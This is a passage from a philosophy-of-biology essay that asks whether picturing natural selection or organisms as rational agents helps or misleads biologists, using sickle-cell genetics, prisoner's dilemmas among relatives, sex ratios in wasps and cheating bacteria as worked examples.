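This agent would choose exactly the share at which selection stops. That is a success for the defender, because the restriction comes from how inheritance works, which biologists can establish without knowing how common *S* is.

With a small change to the example, selection no longer leads to the outcome a rational agent would choose. Add a third version of the gene, *C*, with invented fitnesses of 1.1 for *CC*, 0.9 for *AC* and 0.7 for *CS*. If a single *C* appears in the population just described, it will be paired with *A* eight times in nine and with *S* otherwise. Its average fitness is therefore (8/9 × 0.9) + (1/9 × 0.7), or about 0.88, which is below the population's average of 0.911, so *C* tends to disappear. Yet if everyone had two copies of *C*, average fitness would be 1.1, and an agent who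 could set the shares would choose that directly.

We can make the prediction correct by adding the assumption that the agent never accepts a loss now for a gain later. But a rational agent would sometimes accept such a loss, as even a weak chess player does when giving up a pawn to win a queen.

### Queller's allele

In the exchange published by Dennett and colleagues, Queller explains why agent talk can lead to mistakes about sickle-cell disease. Malaria resistance and healthy blood cells are both useful, so someone who thinks only about good traits would expect people to have both. Queller calls this "a failure of knowledge, not a failure of the metaphor". A biologist who didn't know how the gene affects the body would get the wrong answer with any method, including a full genetic model.

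Queller thinks that once we know the genetics, we can reason correctly in terms of agents if we choose the right ones. Each version of the gene, or allele, does badly when paired with a copy of itself and well when paired with the other version, so its prospects depend on how common each version is. He can't see any property of individual people that selection is optimizing here, and he concludes that it sometimes works better to treat genes, rather than organisms, as strategic agents.

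He is right that no method would work if we didn't know the genetics. But people take the intentional stance toward a chess computer because it lets them predict the machine without knowing its program. Queller similarly says that optimality arguments about organisms are useful because they work even when we don't know how genes produce a trait, and he finds it remarkable how often they succeed. With sickle-cell disease, we need the genetic details before we can even tell which agent to imagine. By then we have the fitnesses of all three genotypes, and "does badly beside a copy of itself" describes the formula for *S*.

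It is also hard to say what the *S* allele, viewed as an agent, has chosen. An agent that wanted to spread would always want an *A* for a partner, but the allele can't pick its partners. It stops spreading at 11% because copies of *A* do equally well at that frequency. Thinking of the allele as an agent may help someone remember the direction of selection, but it doesn't give another way to find the 11%.

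### A dilemma between relatives

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

You are better off by 1 if you defect, whatever your partner does. Decision theorists say defection dominates cooperation, and under the dominance principle a rational agent never chooses a dominated option. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

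The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an evolutionary version of the game in which members of a population play one another and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Here the payoffs are the number of offspring an animal gains or loses by playing, and each animal inherits its move from its parent.

Skyrms (2007) points out that every explanation of cooperation in this game either changes the game or drops the assumption that partners meet at random. In a large population with random pairing, defectors do better on average, as the free-riders did among the altruists. The heuristic gives the right answer in this case, since a rational agent who follows the dominance principle defects, and the whole population eventually does too.

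Animals often don't meet at random. If they stay near the place where they were born, their neighbours tend to be relatives, who tend to have inherited the same move. Suppose that with probability *r* an animal's partner is of its own type, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. If *q* is the share of cooperators, then the chance of having a cooperative partner is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*q* for a cooperator, and (1 − *r*)*q* for a defector.

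These chances differ by *r*. As with the helpers and free-riders, cooperation spreads when this difference times the benefit exceeds the cost. Here 3*r* must be greater than 1, so *r* must be above one third.

But defection still dominates, because any cooperator would gain 1 by defecting if its partner's move stayed the same. An agent who follows the dominance principle would therefore defect at every value of *r* below 1, while selection favours cooperation at every value above one third. Sober concludes that the heuristic fails here if the dominance principle is a correct rule for rational deliberation. He leaves the conclusion conditional because some theories of rational choice reject the principle in cases of this kind.

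### Two theories of rational choice

Suppose you play the dilemma once against an exact replica of yourself, who will reason just as you do. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about what you will receive. If you cooperate, that is strong evidence that your replica is cooperating too, so you can expect 2 rather than 0. Causal decision theorists object that your choice has no effect on the replica, who may already have moved, so you should defect and take the extra 1.

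The dispute also applies to the population. Suppose that a fifth of the animals cooperate and that *r* is one half. A causal theorist evaluates both moves using a 20% chance of meeting a cooperator. An evidential theorist uses 60% for cooperating and 10% for defecting, because that is how often each type actually meets cooperators.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff with the partner's chances held fixed | −0.4 | 0.6 |
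| Expected payoff given one's own move | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Difference between the two | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The first row follows Leonard Savage's decision theory and the second follows Richard Jeffrey's. The second row also gives the average payoffs in the population, which determine what spreads. Skyrms (2002) connects the table with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness, which explains altruism by counting effects on relatives as well as on an animal's own reproduction. Skyrms identifies Hamilton's correction with Jeffrey's figure minus Savage's, which is the bottom row. Together, the corrections favour cooperation by 1.5, or 3*r*, which more than makes up for its cost.

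A defender can keep the heuristic by saying that a rational agent follows evidential decision theory. When animals are paired at random, this theory agrees with causal decision theory in recommending defection, because one animal's move is then no evidence about the other's. When relatives are paired, selection can favor cooperation, and only an evidential agent would cooperate too.

This rescue depends on taking one side in a long argument about rationality. Jeffrey himself revised his theory in 1983 so that it could satisfy the dominance principle. If we choose the evidential theory only because it matches what evolves, we are using evolution to decide what counts as rational, and the match can't also be evidence that evolution is rational.

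The two theories also disagree over a question that doesn't matter for selection. A person facing a replica must choose, so it is reasonable to ask what would happen if they switched. The animals don't choose, because each inherits its move. If one cooperator had defected instead, it would have had one more offspring, as the causal theorist thinks. But cooperation spreads because cooperators actually have more offspring on average than defectors. Those averages depend on who lives beside whom, and we can calculate them without either theory.

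The defender can instead change the agent's goal. Suppose the agent values each of its partner's offspring at *r* times one of its own. By cooperating, it then loses 1 and gains 3*r*, whatever the partner does. If *r* is above one third, cooperation dominates, so even a causal decision theorist would recommend it. Queller's calculation about siblings used this kind of goal. The goal makes good sense for relatives, but it can't be the goal of each gene in Godfrey-Smith's example of two helper genes, whose carriers never help their own kind.

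Paternotte (2020) uses the methods of Okasha and others to argue that there is unlikely to be one quantity that individuals always act as if they were maximizing, however complicated their social lives. Without such a quantity, anyone using the agent heuristic has to work out what the agent wants in each new case before making a prediction. Paternotte still thinks that a more global way of looking for what evolution maximizes can help biologists think.

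### A known number of rounds

Sober also considers repeated play between the same two individuals for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose animals are paired at random and play ten rounds with the same payoffs. Some play "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move, while the rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat players score 20 each. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and then defects too, while the defector scores a total of 3. If *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players, they do better when 20*x* − (1 − *x*) is greater than 3*x*, so they take over once they make up more than one eighteenth of the population, or about 5.6%.

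Game theorists argue that fully rational players would defect from the start. In the tenth and last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both will defect. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, they will defect then too, and so on back to the first.

Selection can go through the same steps, but only if the right mutants appear. An animal that played tit for tat for nine rounds and then defected would score 21 against a tit-for-tat player, while two tit-for-tat players score only 20 each, so the new type would spread. After that, a type that defected from the ninth round onwards could spread. The population might continue this way until everyone always defects, or it might go on cooperating for a very long time because no such mutation occurs.

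The repeated game is a weaker objection to the heuristic than the single game between relatives. If the agent can choose only between tit for tat and constant defection, and knows that tit for tat is common enough, it will choose the strategy that selection favors. Its choice will differ only if it can also reason about strategies that no animal in the population has.

### Whose fitness rises

Selection lowered average fitness when the altruists paired at random. The fall is much larger in the dilemma with random pairing, for example if the population consists almost entirely of cooperators when the first defector appears.

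| Cooperators | Average payoff to a cooperator | Average payoff to a defector | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.97 | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Defectors' payoff is 1 higher than cooperators' at every stage, so defectors keep spreading, and the average payoff falls from almost 2 to 0. In 1971 Hamilton wrote of this situation that "it 'pays' natural selection to take the selfish course consistently". Skyrms quotes the passage as an example of how even experts can describe inclusive fitness misleadingly. It is hard to see how selection benefits, since by the end every animal, including the descendants of the first defector, has two fewer offspring than when everyone cooperated.

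With *r* at one half, the average payoff is still twice the share of cooperators, but now the cooperators spread and the average climbs towards 2. An agent who wanted the population to flourish would want cooperation in both cases. To predict the outcome, we need to know who meets whom, and once we know that, we can work out the payoffs directly.

Selection does raise average fitness under some conditions. If one gene is involved, each genotype has a constant fitness, and a large population mates at random, then selection never lowers the average from one generation to the next. Sickle-cell disease met these conditions, and the average rose from 0.900 to 0.911 as *S* spread to its resting point. For creatures that breed without sex and have constant fitnesses, there is an exact rule:

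increase in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When a tenth of the moths were dark and had three offspring each, and the rest had two, the mean was 2.1 and the variance was 0.09. The rule gives an increase in the mean of 0.09/2.1, or about 0.043. The dark share rose to 14.3%, which makes the new mean 2.143.

Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Gardner relied on, is a more general statement of this kind. Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness at any time equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time. Because of two qualifications, this gives much less reason to expect steady improvement than it may seem to.

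Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean only the part that comes from the average effects of individual alleles, which biologists call additive variance. When *S* makes up 11% of the copies, people's fitness still ranges from 0.2 to 1. But *A* and *S* have the same average effect, so the additive variance is zero and the theorem predicts no further increase in mean fitness. This prediction is correct, even though four fifths of the population don't have the best genotype.

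The other qualification is that the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. George Price, who reworked Fisher's argument in 1972, concluded that Fisher meant only the change that comes directly from selection altering gene frequencies, with the genes' surroundings, including other genes and other animals, held fixed. Suppose that in the dilemma with random pairing, the share of cooperators falls by one percentage point. Replacing cooperators with defectors, who each do better by 1, adds 0.01 to average fitness. But everyone now has a slightly smaller chance of receiving help worth 3, which subtracts 0.03. Average fitness falls by 0.02, yet Fisher's theorem is still true because it describes only the gain of 0.01.

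Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that average fitness can also fall when every genotype has a constant fitness, if fitness depends on more than one gene. Suppose creatures that carry one copy of each gene have fitness 1 if they are *AB* or *ab*, but 0.5 if they are *Ab* or *aB*. A population that is half *AB* and half *ab* has an average fitness of 1. If they mate at random and the two genes are inherited independently, a quarter of the offspring will have a bad combination. The average will drop to 0.875 because sex breaks up good combinations faster than selection can restore them.

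### Luck that everyone shares

Okasha's book discusses six areas in which adaptation and rationality have seemed to diverge, which Wilson lists as cooperation, fairness, trust, intransitive preferences, risky choice, and choices between rewards at different times. Okasha replies to all six arguments. Risky choice is a good test of the heuristic because an animal's expected number of offspring looks so much like the expected payoff of a gamble.

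In a hypothetical plant species that lives for one year and reproduces asexually, a cautious type always leaves three offspring. A bold type leaves six in a wet year and one in a dry year, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The bold type leaves an average of 3.5 offspring, so an agent who wanted the highest average would choose to be bold.

If the whole population has the same weather, the cautious type usually does better. After one wet year and one dry year, a bold plant has 6 × 1 = 6 descendants and a cautious one has 3 × 3 = 9. After five of each, the figures are 7,776 and 59,049. The expected number of bold descendants after ten years is still higher, at about 276,000, but that average depends heavily on unlikely runs of wet years. Over a long period, the cautious type is almost certain to replace the bold one.

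Suppose the plants live on scattered patches, and rain falls on each independently. Every year about half the bold plants have six offspring and half have one, so the bold type as a whole multiplies by 3.5 and boldness spreads.

Each bold plant takes the same gamble in both cases, so anyone who looked only at one plant's possible outcomes and their probabilities would have to give the same advice in both. But selection favours a different type in each. We could describe an agent who fears bad luck only when its relatives suffer it at the same time, which is perhaps a sensible preference for someone who cares about the survival of a family line. But we would attribute that preference to the plants only after working out which type grows faster.

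### Whether a constrained chooser is still a chooser

Defenders can say that every rational agent works within limits. A shopper with twenty pounds isn't irrational for not buying a coat she can't afford. Dennett's chess player can take into account that a program looks only four moves ahead and still predict its moves by asking what it will try to do. So perhaps selection is a chooser with severe limits, such as having to use the variants that turn up and follow the rules of inheritance.

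The comparison is fair when we can state the limits in advance and the agent's goal stays the same. The restricted agent in the sickle-cell case met both conditions. Even without knowing how common *S* was, we could tell that parents can't choose which gene a child receives, and this limit led to an exact prediction that could have been wrong.

The later repairs changed the agent as well as its options. To agree with selection about *C*, the agent had to refuse any temporary loss. To cooperate with relatives, it needed either a disputed theory of rational choice or a concern for its partner's offspring. In the plant case, its attitude to risk had to depend on whether others shared its luck. If we can adjust the agent's goals, foresight and decision theory after seeing each result, we can always find an agent that would have chosen it, and the stance then yields no predictions of its own.

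An agent that, in each generation, prefers whichever type now leaves more offspring on average would fit every case without adjustment. It never looks ahead, and it has no interest in variants that don't exist or in how the population as a whole is doing. Its preferences always match the outcome of selection, but to find them we have to work out the average number of offspring for each type, which we did for the moths without an agent. Similarly, we could treat a ball on a hillside as wanting to get as low as it can while feeling only the slope beneath it. That would correctly predict that the ball may come to rest in a hollow halfway down, but we could also predict this from a map of the slope.

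The heuristic is more useful where imagining an ordinary agent gives the right answer without special adjustments. This should happen roughly when an individual's success depends little on what others do, inheritance allows the best type to become common, and individuals don't all share the same luck. The colour of the moths meets these conditions, and the number of eggs a bird lays may too. In such cases the biologist asks what a moth or a bird would choose for itself, so the heuristic's success supports treating organisms as agents, which Okasha allows, but gives little support to the idea that selection is an agent.

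## Whether agent talk has helped or misled biologists

Dennett says the intentional stance is justified by the predictions it yields. In biology, this could mean that imagining agents helps people think of true predictions they would otherwise have missed, or that it yields predictions no model of a population can give. The history of biology and the psychology of reasoning bear on the first claim. We can test the second by checking whether a result derived with an agent can also be derived without one.

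Gardner defends only the first. He thinks people find logical problems much easier when they are about agents with goals, so biologists are more likely to notice a pattern by thinking about what an organism is trying to do than by following gene frequencies. He adds that even those who derive a result without agents often translate it into talk of agents to understand it. According to Veit, Gardner accepts that biologists could in principle do without agents.

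### A wasp's choice of sons

Fisher's model explains why most species produce about as many sons as daughters, but it assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) asked what would happen if males competed only with their neighbours. Many small parasitoid wasps live this way. They lay their eggs in or on another insect, which the young eat. The young mate where they grew up, so a male can mate only with females from the same host. The mated females then fly off to find new hosts.

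Suppose *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on one host, a share *r* of each brood is male, and each mother wants as many grandchildren as possible. A mother gets one family of grandchildren from each daughter and one from each female that a son mates with. If her son mates with her daughter, she counts that family twice, once through each parent. One mother considers having one more son and one fewer daughter.

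- There are (1 − *r*)/*r* females for every male on the host, so the extra son can expect that many mates. But a fraction 1/*n* of the males are his brothers, and he takes that fraction of his mates from them. The mother's real gain is (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *r*)/*r*.
- She loses the one family that the daughter would have produced. The daughter would also have been a mate for some male, who would have been the mother's own son with probability 1/*n*. The total cost is 1 + 1/*n*.

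The mother has no reason to change her brood when the gain equals the cost:

(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *r*)/*r* = 1 + 1/*n*, which gives *r* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*.

For a mother alone on a host, the formula gives 0% sons. An extra son could only take mates from his brothers, so she should lay just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. With two mothers the formula gives 25% sons, and with ten it gives 45%. As the number of mothers grows, the proportion approaches Fisher's 50%.

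The other derivation has no mother who wants anything. Suppose nearly all the females in a large population lay a share *r* of sons, and a rare mutation makes its carriers lay a share *s* instead. A carrier shares her host with *n* − 1 ordinary females. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, count the copies of her genes that reach the next generation. Apart from a constant factor, the number is

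*W* = (1 − *s*) + [*s* / (*s* + (*n* − 1)*r*)] × [(1 − *s*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)].

The first term counts copies that pass through her daughters. The second multiplies her sons' share of the males on the host by the number of females there. Ordinary females on other hosts score 2(1 − *r*), so the mutation spreads if *W* is higher than that. Selection comes to rest at a value of *r* that no mutation can improve on. There the slope of *W* must be zero when *s* equals *r*, which means that

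(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *r*)/*r* − 1 − 1/*n* = 0.

This is the same as the mother's equation, and it has a term for everything she weighed. The two derivations agree because we gave her the goal of maximizing the quantity that the fitness equation measures.

The argument is easier to find and remember when told from the mother's point of view. Most people can see at once why a son who competes only with his brothers is a waste, but few would see it in the formula for *W*. The case therefore supports the claim that talking about agents helps people think, though the agent here is a wasp rather than Mother Nature.

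Hamilton used both kinds of reasoning. He imagined a wasp that finds an unused host and knows that a second female, who will be able to tell that she is second, will arrive later with probability *p*. He calculated that sons should make up *p*²/(1 + *p*)² of the first wasp's offspring and *p*/(1 + *p*)² of the second's, or 11% and 22% if *p* is one half. Hamilton wrote that one could reach this result by supposing that each wasp considers the other's intelligent policy or, "more realistically", that the species gradually "learned" it through selection.

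### Where the imaginary mother goes wrong

A mother who shares a host might want to have more grandchildren than her neighbour, rather than as many as possible. If both lay 25% sons, each scores 1.5 on the formula for *W*. If one switches to 50%, she scores 1.33 and her neighbour 1.17, so she comes out ahead but both do worse than before. Hamilton showed that 50% is the unbeatable choice for a mother who only wants to outdo her neighbour.

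Selection favours 25% sons because each wasp's genes compete with those of the whole population. In a population where everyone lays 50% sons, ordinary females have a fitness of 1. A mutant who lays 25% sons has a fitness of 1.17, while the neighbour sharing her host has 1.33. The mutation spreads even though every carrier does worse than her neighbour, which Taylor and Bulmer describe as a kind of local altruism. We can't tell from the idea of a rational mother whether her goal should be to outdo her neighbour or the rest of the population. Gardner says evolutionary theory can settle such questions, and here it does, but then we are using the fitness equation to choose her goal.

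The imaginary mother also gets the wrong number for real wasps. A male wasp hatches from an unfertilized egg, so he has a mother but no father. When Hamilton simulated this kind of inheritance on a computer with two mothers to a host, the population settled at between 20.5% and 21.5% sons, and he couldn't explain why it wasn't 25%. Taylor and Bulmer solved the problem thirteen years later with a detailed genetic model. For species with this kind of inheritance, they found that the share of sons should be

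(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / *n*(4*n* − 1).

With two mothers this is 3/14, or 21.4%.

| Mothers on the host | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sons, simple formula (%) | 0 | 25 | 33.3 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Sons, with wasp inheritance (%) | 0 | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.9 | 43.8 | 50 |

The difference arises because these wasps often mate with their brothers. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, explain that inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. We can correct the imaginary mother by making her value daughters more, but we need the genetics to know how much more. Here the population model gave the right prediction first and we had to adjust the agent to match it, which counts against the claim that agent talk yields predictions a population model can't.

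### What wasps actually lay

*Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, provided an early test of Hamilton's model. Hamilton reported experiments by Wylie in which control females produced 20% sons. The figure rose to 59% when the host already held another wasp's eggs and other females were walking over it. The model predicted a rise, but to no more than 50%, however many mothers shared a host. Hamilton thought the model left out too many factors, such as the extra deaths on crowded hosts, for an exact comparison.

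The general pattern has held up well since then. According to *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, females of many species, especially parasitoid wasps, lay a higher proportion of sons when more females are laying on the same patch. Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis*, also regard the theory as well supported. But they note that a lone *Nasonia* mother lays slightly more sons than she seems to need, perhaps as insurance against some of them being infertile. They also found that genetic differences among 25 inbred lines accounted for about 11% of the variation in sex ratio. We might not expect such differences if selection had left only a single best rule.

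Some predictions have failed. One was that a female *Nasonia* wasp who has mated with her brother should lay more daughters than one who has mated with an unrelated male. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, found that females make no such adjustment. A rational mother would adjust if she knew her mate was her brother, so the obvious explanation is that the wasps can't recognize their brothers. That may be true, but we couldn't have predicted it by treating the wasp as an agent or by using the fitness equation.

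Pollinating fig wasps, which aren't parasitoids, mate inside the fig where they hatch. In many species, mothers die in the fig where they lay their eggs, so researchers can count them. Greeff and Kjellberg reviewed 36 datasets covering 25 species. The share of sons nearly always rises with the number of mothers, but by less than the theory predicts. Across 39 species, mothers that are alone in a fig produce 12% sons on average.

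Fig wasps produce a larger share of sons when several mothers lay in the same fig, and they do so in a simpler way than the story of a calculating mother suggests. For *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (2015), Wang, Sun and colleagues killed mothers of five species one hour after they began laying. Between 66% and 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% when the mothers lived out their lives. These wasps tend to lay their sons first. When several share a fig, they get in one another's way and each lays fewer eggs, so the share of sons rises even if no wasp responds to the number of rivals.

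This can't be the whole explanation. In two other species, researchers put a fertile female in a fig with companions who couldn't produce young, and she had more sons than she would have had alone. But Greeff and Kjellberg think biologists have exaggerated both how closely fig wasps fit the theory and how subtle their adjustments are. They calculate that most of the benefit comes from simply laying far fewer sons than daughters. In a population where everyone else lays 50% sons, a mother alone in a fig raises her fitness by 80% if she lays only 10%. Responding to the exact number of mothers adds much less.

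The fig wasp case may be the closest here to the bad examples Dennett asked for. Greeff and Kjellberg don't blame agent talk for the exaggeration, and some of their complaints are about statistics, such as averages that hide how individual mothers behave. Still, someone who pictures a mother assessing her rivals has less reason to wonder whether she simply lays her sons first. Okasha, writing about bees, had warned of the same confusion between why a behaviour evolved and what makes the animal do it.

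The hardest case for the theory is *Melittobia*, a genus of parasitoid wasps. *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps* calls their sex ratios "scandalous". Only 1% to 5% of their young are male, and this hardly changes when more mothers are present. One natural population of *Melittobia australica* averaged 6.7 mothers to a patch, and for seven unrelated mothers the formula for wasps gives 41% sons. The same study found that females who laid 10% or 20% sons had higher fitness than those who laid the usual proportion, so the typical mother didn't seem to be doing what was best for her.

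Keio University (2021) announced that a team including Yoshitaka Kamimura, Jun Abe and Stuart West had explained why *Melittobia* mothers produce so few males. The mothers take account of whether they are related to the other mothers on the host, and related mothers cooperate by producing few males. This makes good sense for an agent who cares about her relatives, but biologists worked it out only after decades of puzzling data.

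Much the same happened with *Sclerodermus*, another genus in which mothers share a host. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* reports that only about 7% of their young are male. Observations of wasps in the same family had shown that the sex ratio depended on both the number of mothers and whether they were sisters. In *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, Gardner and Hardy (2020) then used inclusive fitness to work out what mothers should do in each case, and their predictions matched the observations.

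Cooperation may not be the right explanation for *Sclerodermus*, however. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* that it accounts for the direction of the sex-ratio bias but not its size. They propose instead that some mothers dominate the production of males and suppress the others' sons, for example by killing them. Cooperation between sisters and domination by rivals both make convincing stories about agents, so biologists have to decide between them by working out how many sons each would lead to.

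### A moth and a mole-rat

These explanations came after the observations, so they are weaker evidence that agent talk helps than a successful prediction would be. Darwin made the most famous such prediction in 1862, after examining an orchid from Madagascar, *Angraecum sesquipedale*, which keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903.

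Darwin began with how the flower works. A moth picks up the orchid's pollen only if it pushes its head firmly against the flower, and it will do that only if the nectar is just within reach. This reasoning applies the design stance to the flower and adds the modest assumption that moths seek nectar. Selection explains how the tube and the tongue could both have become so long. Moths with longer tongues got more nectar, and orchids with longer tubes spread more pollen because moths had to push harder against them. But the prediction didn't depend on this history, since someone who believed that God had made the orchid could have predicted the same moth.

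The American biologist Richard Alexander made a more elaborate prediction in the 1970s. In eusocial species such as ants and termites, most members of a colony don't breed but help raise the young of the few that do. Biologists knew of no mammal that lived this way, but Alexander described in lectures what one would be like. It would probably be a burrowing rodent of the dry tropics that fed on large underground tubers. Its nest would be in hard soil, safe from most predators, and the colony could expand it. One listener recognized the animal as the naked mole-rat, an African rodent that few people had studied. Jennifer Jarvis, who was already studying the species, reported in 1981 that only one female in a colony breeds.

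Alexander compared termites with other animals and asked when staying to help would spread an animal's genes better than leaving to breed. Picturing a young animal deciding whether to leave home might well help someone think of the right conditions. Those conditions are about food, predators and the effort of digging a new burrow, which affect how many young an animal or its relatives can raise, whether or not it decides anything. So Alexander relied mainly on reasoning about selection, though imagining a mole-rat's choice may have helped. Neither he nor Darwin needed to ask what natural selection itself wanted.

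People also tend to remember successes, so two of them can't replace the full comparison of good and bad results that Godfrey-Smith described. The moth and the mole-rat are better evidence for a claim that hardly anyone in this dispute denies, that evolutionary reasoning can produce surprising and correct predictions.

### Bacteria that cheat

Veit accepted Dennett's challenge to find cases where agent talk has done harm. He thinks it can keep biologists from considering good hypotheses, and his main examples are two experiments on bacteria that biologists call cheats.

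*Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally lives as separate cells floating in liquid. (Veit calls these cells eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, but they are bacteria.) In a beaker, some cells soon mutate and start making a glue that holds their offspring together. Making the glue takes energy, but it lets the cells form a mat on the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Further mutations produce cells that live in the mat without making glue. These cheats multiply quickly until the mat weakens and collapses.

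Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that cheats, though they seem to harm a mat, might also be its way of reproducing, because they can leave and found another mat elsewhere. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014 by comparing life cycles that kept the cheats with ones that removed them. Veit reports that the groups that kept their cheats ended up with higher fitness. He thinks the hypothesis looks simple in hindsight, and that nobody had proposed it before because the word "cheat" made these cells sound like a problem for the group to solve.

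The other example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that hunts other microbes. When food runs out, the cells gather into a structure called a fruiting body, in which only some of them survive as spores. Francesca Fiegna and colleagues studied a strain that couldn't make viable spores by itself and survived starvation only by joining the fruiting bodies of others. In their 2006 experiment, this cheating strain caused cooperation to break down, then mutated into a new type that did very well socially and no longer needed a host. The period of cheating had led to something new, because the mutation hadn't simply repaired the original defect.

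The biologist Corina Tarnita drew on both experiments in 2017 when she proposed replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with more neutral terms, such as "producers" and "non-producers". She thinks this would let biologists consider more hypotheses. Veit is sympathetic but doubts that biologists could give up the old words quickly.

These cases are weak evidence of harm. Veit doesn't identify anyone who thought of the right hypothesis and rejected it because of the word "cheat". The people who made the discoveries used the word in their own titles, Rainey and Kerr in *Cheats as first propagules* and Fiegna and colleagues in *Evolution of an obligate social cheater to a superior cooperator*. The language may have slowed them down, or the surprising idea of a useful cheat may have helped them see what was worth testing. A better test would be to describe the same bacteria to two groups of biologists,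 using "cheats" for one group and "non-producers" for the other, and compare the hypotheses each group proposed.

The models biologists used may also have misled them. Tarnita observes that most models of cooperation contain only two strategies and rarely allow for new ones, although bacteria evolve fast enough for new mutations to matter. A model with only producers and non-producers would have missed the new type of *Myxococcus* just as completely. The neutral term "non-producer" also omits whether a cell benefits from other cells' glue, since it applies equally to a cell that makes no glue and floats alone.

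A defender of agent talk can say that the biologists' mistake was to choose the wrong agent. This fits Gardner's point that a biologist has to specify the agent. A cell that uses the glue without making any is a cheat if the agent is a glue-making cell, but more like a seed if the agent is the whole mat. Veit himself says biologists may have been wrong to call these cells cheats, and he admits that it is hard to tell beforehand whether treating something as an agent will help or harm.

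This reply explains the result well, but it would have been less useful before the experiment. Treating the mat as an agent that wants to reproduce makes sense only if mats can reproduce, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues were investigating whether cheats made this possible. As with the wasps, we know which agent to imagine once we know what helps what to spread. A biologist using agent talk could still have usefully asked whether the mat was the agent. The example suggests that agent talk is dangerous mainly when biologists settle on one agent and stop trying others.

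### What people see, and what learners understand

Veit has better evidence for his claim that people find it hard not to see things as agents. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a box. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions and goals. Veit also mentions the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a ventriloquist who gives talks with an orangutan puppet. The audience knows that the puppet isn't conscious but can't help responding to it as if it were. If people do this with triangles and puppets, their feeling that an agent explains something is poor evidence that an agent really does explain it.

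Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, describes heavy stones in Death Valley, California, that are pushed across the ground by thin sheets of melting ice and light winds. The stones leave long, nearly straight tracks, which make them look as if they had set out for somewhere by the shortest route. Varella thinks the tendency to see minds in such things evolved because overlooking a real agent could be dangerous.

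Varella also argues that several habits of thought are involved. People may treat a thing as having a function, as pursuing a simple goal without thinking about it, or as having beliefs that could be false. These habits can mislead people about evolution, but Varella thinks they also help biologists find new questions and explain ideas briefly. He doesn't believe that teachers could get rid of them, and warns that a complete ban could backfire.

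An experiment with children suggests that the differences between these habits matter. For *Anthropomorphizing Science* (2013), Cristine Legare, Jonathan Lane and Margaret Evans told 88 children aged 5 to 12 stories about how animals had changed. One version described what the animals wanted, another what they needed to survive, and a third gave an accurate account of natural selection. The children who heard about wants were the least likely to interpret the change scientifically. The story about needs worked about as well as the accurate account, and the researchers suggested that it might help children towards understanding selection.

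This is evidence against describing animals as wanting to change, at least when teaching children. It doesn't count against every statement about what a trait is for, since an animal can need something without having a mind. Talk of needs is also risky, because needing a variant doesn't help produce it, but it did no obvious harm in this experiment.

The result is weak evidence about professional biologists, who already know how selection works, and about talk of Mother Nature, since the stories attributed wants to the animals. Hamilton could imagine a wasp playing a game against her neighbour and then check the answer with algebra and a computer simulation, which revealed that his formula was slightly wrong for wasps. A child who hears that an animal changed because it wanted to has no such way to find the mistake.

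## Whether there is a fact about which reason selection acted on

Hamilton could check his story about a calculating wasp because sons and daughters contribute differently to the next generation. It is harder to check what a trait is for when two properties have always gone together. A frog flicks out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its field of view. Where frogs evolved, these were usually flies. Did selection favour this habit because it catches flies, or because it catches small dark moving things? If the two always coincided, both descriptions fit every meal in the frogs' past, and we can't tell from a record of which frogs ate and bred which description is right.

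### Fodor's dilemma

Fodor first used this sort of problem against Dennett's account of the mind. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), his review of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he argued that the intentionality of minds, their capacity to be about things, is quite different from anything evolutionary adaptation provides. Later, in *Against Darwinism*, he explained that he had set out to criticize evolutionary psychology and ended up doubting adaptationism altogether.

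1. If frogs that catch flies leave more young, and the flies are the small dark things, then frogs that catch small dark things leave more young. So there is selection *of* both.
2. But there could be selection *for* catching flies without selection *for* catching small dark things.
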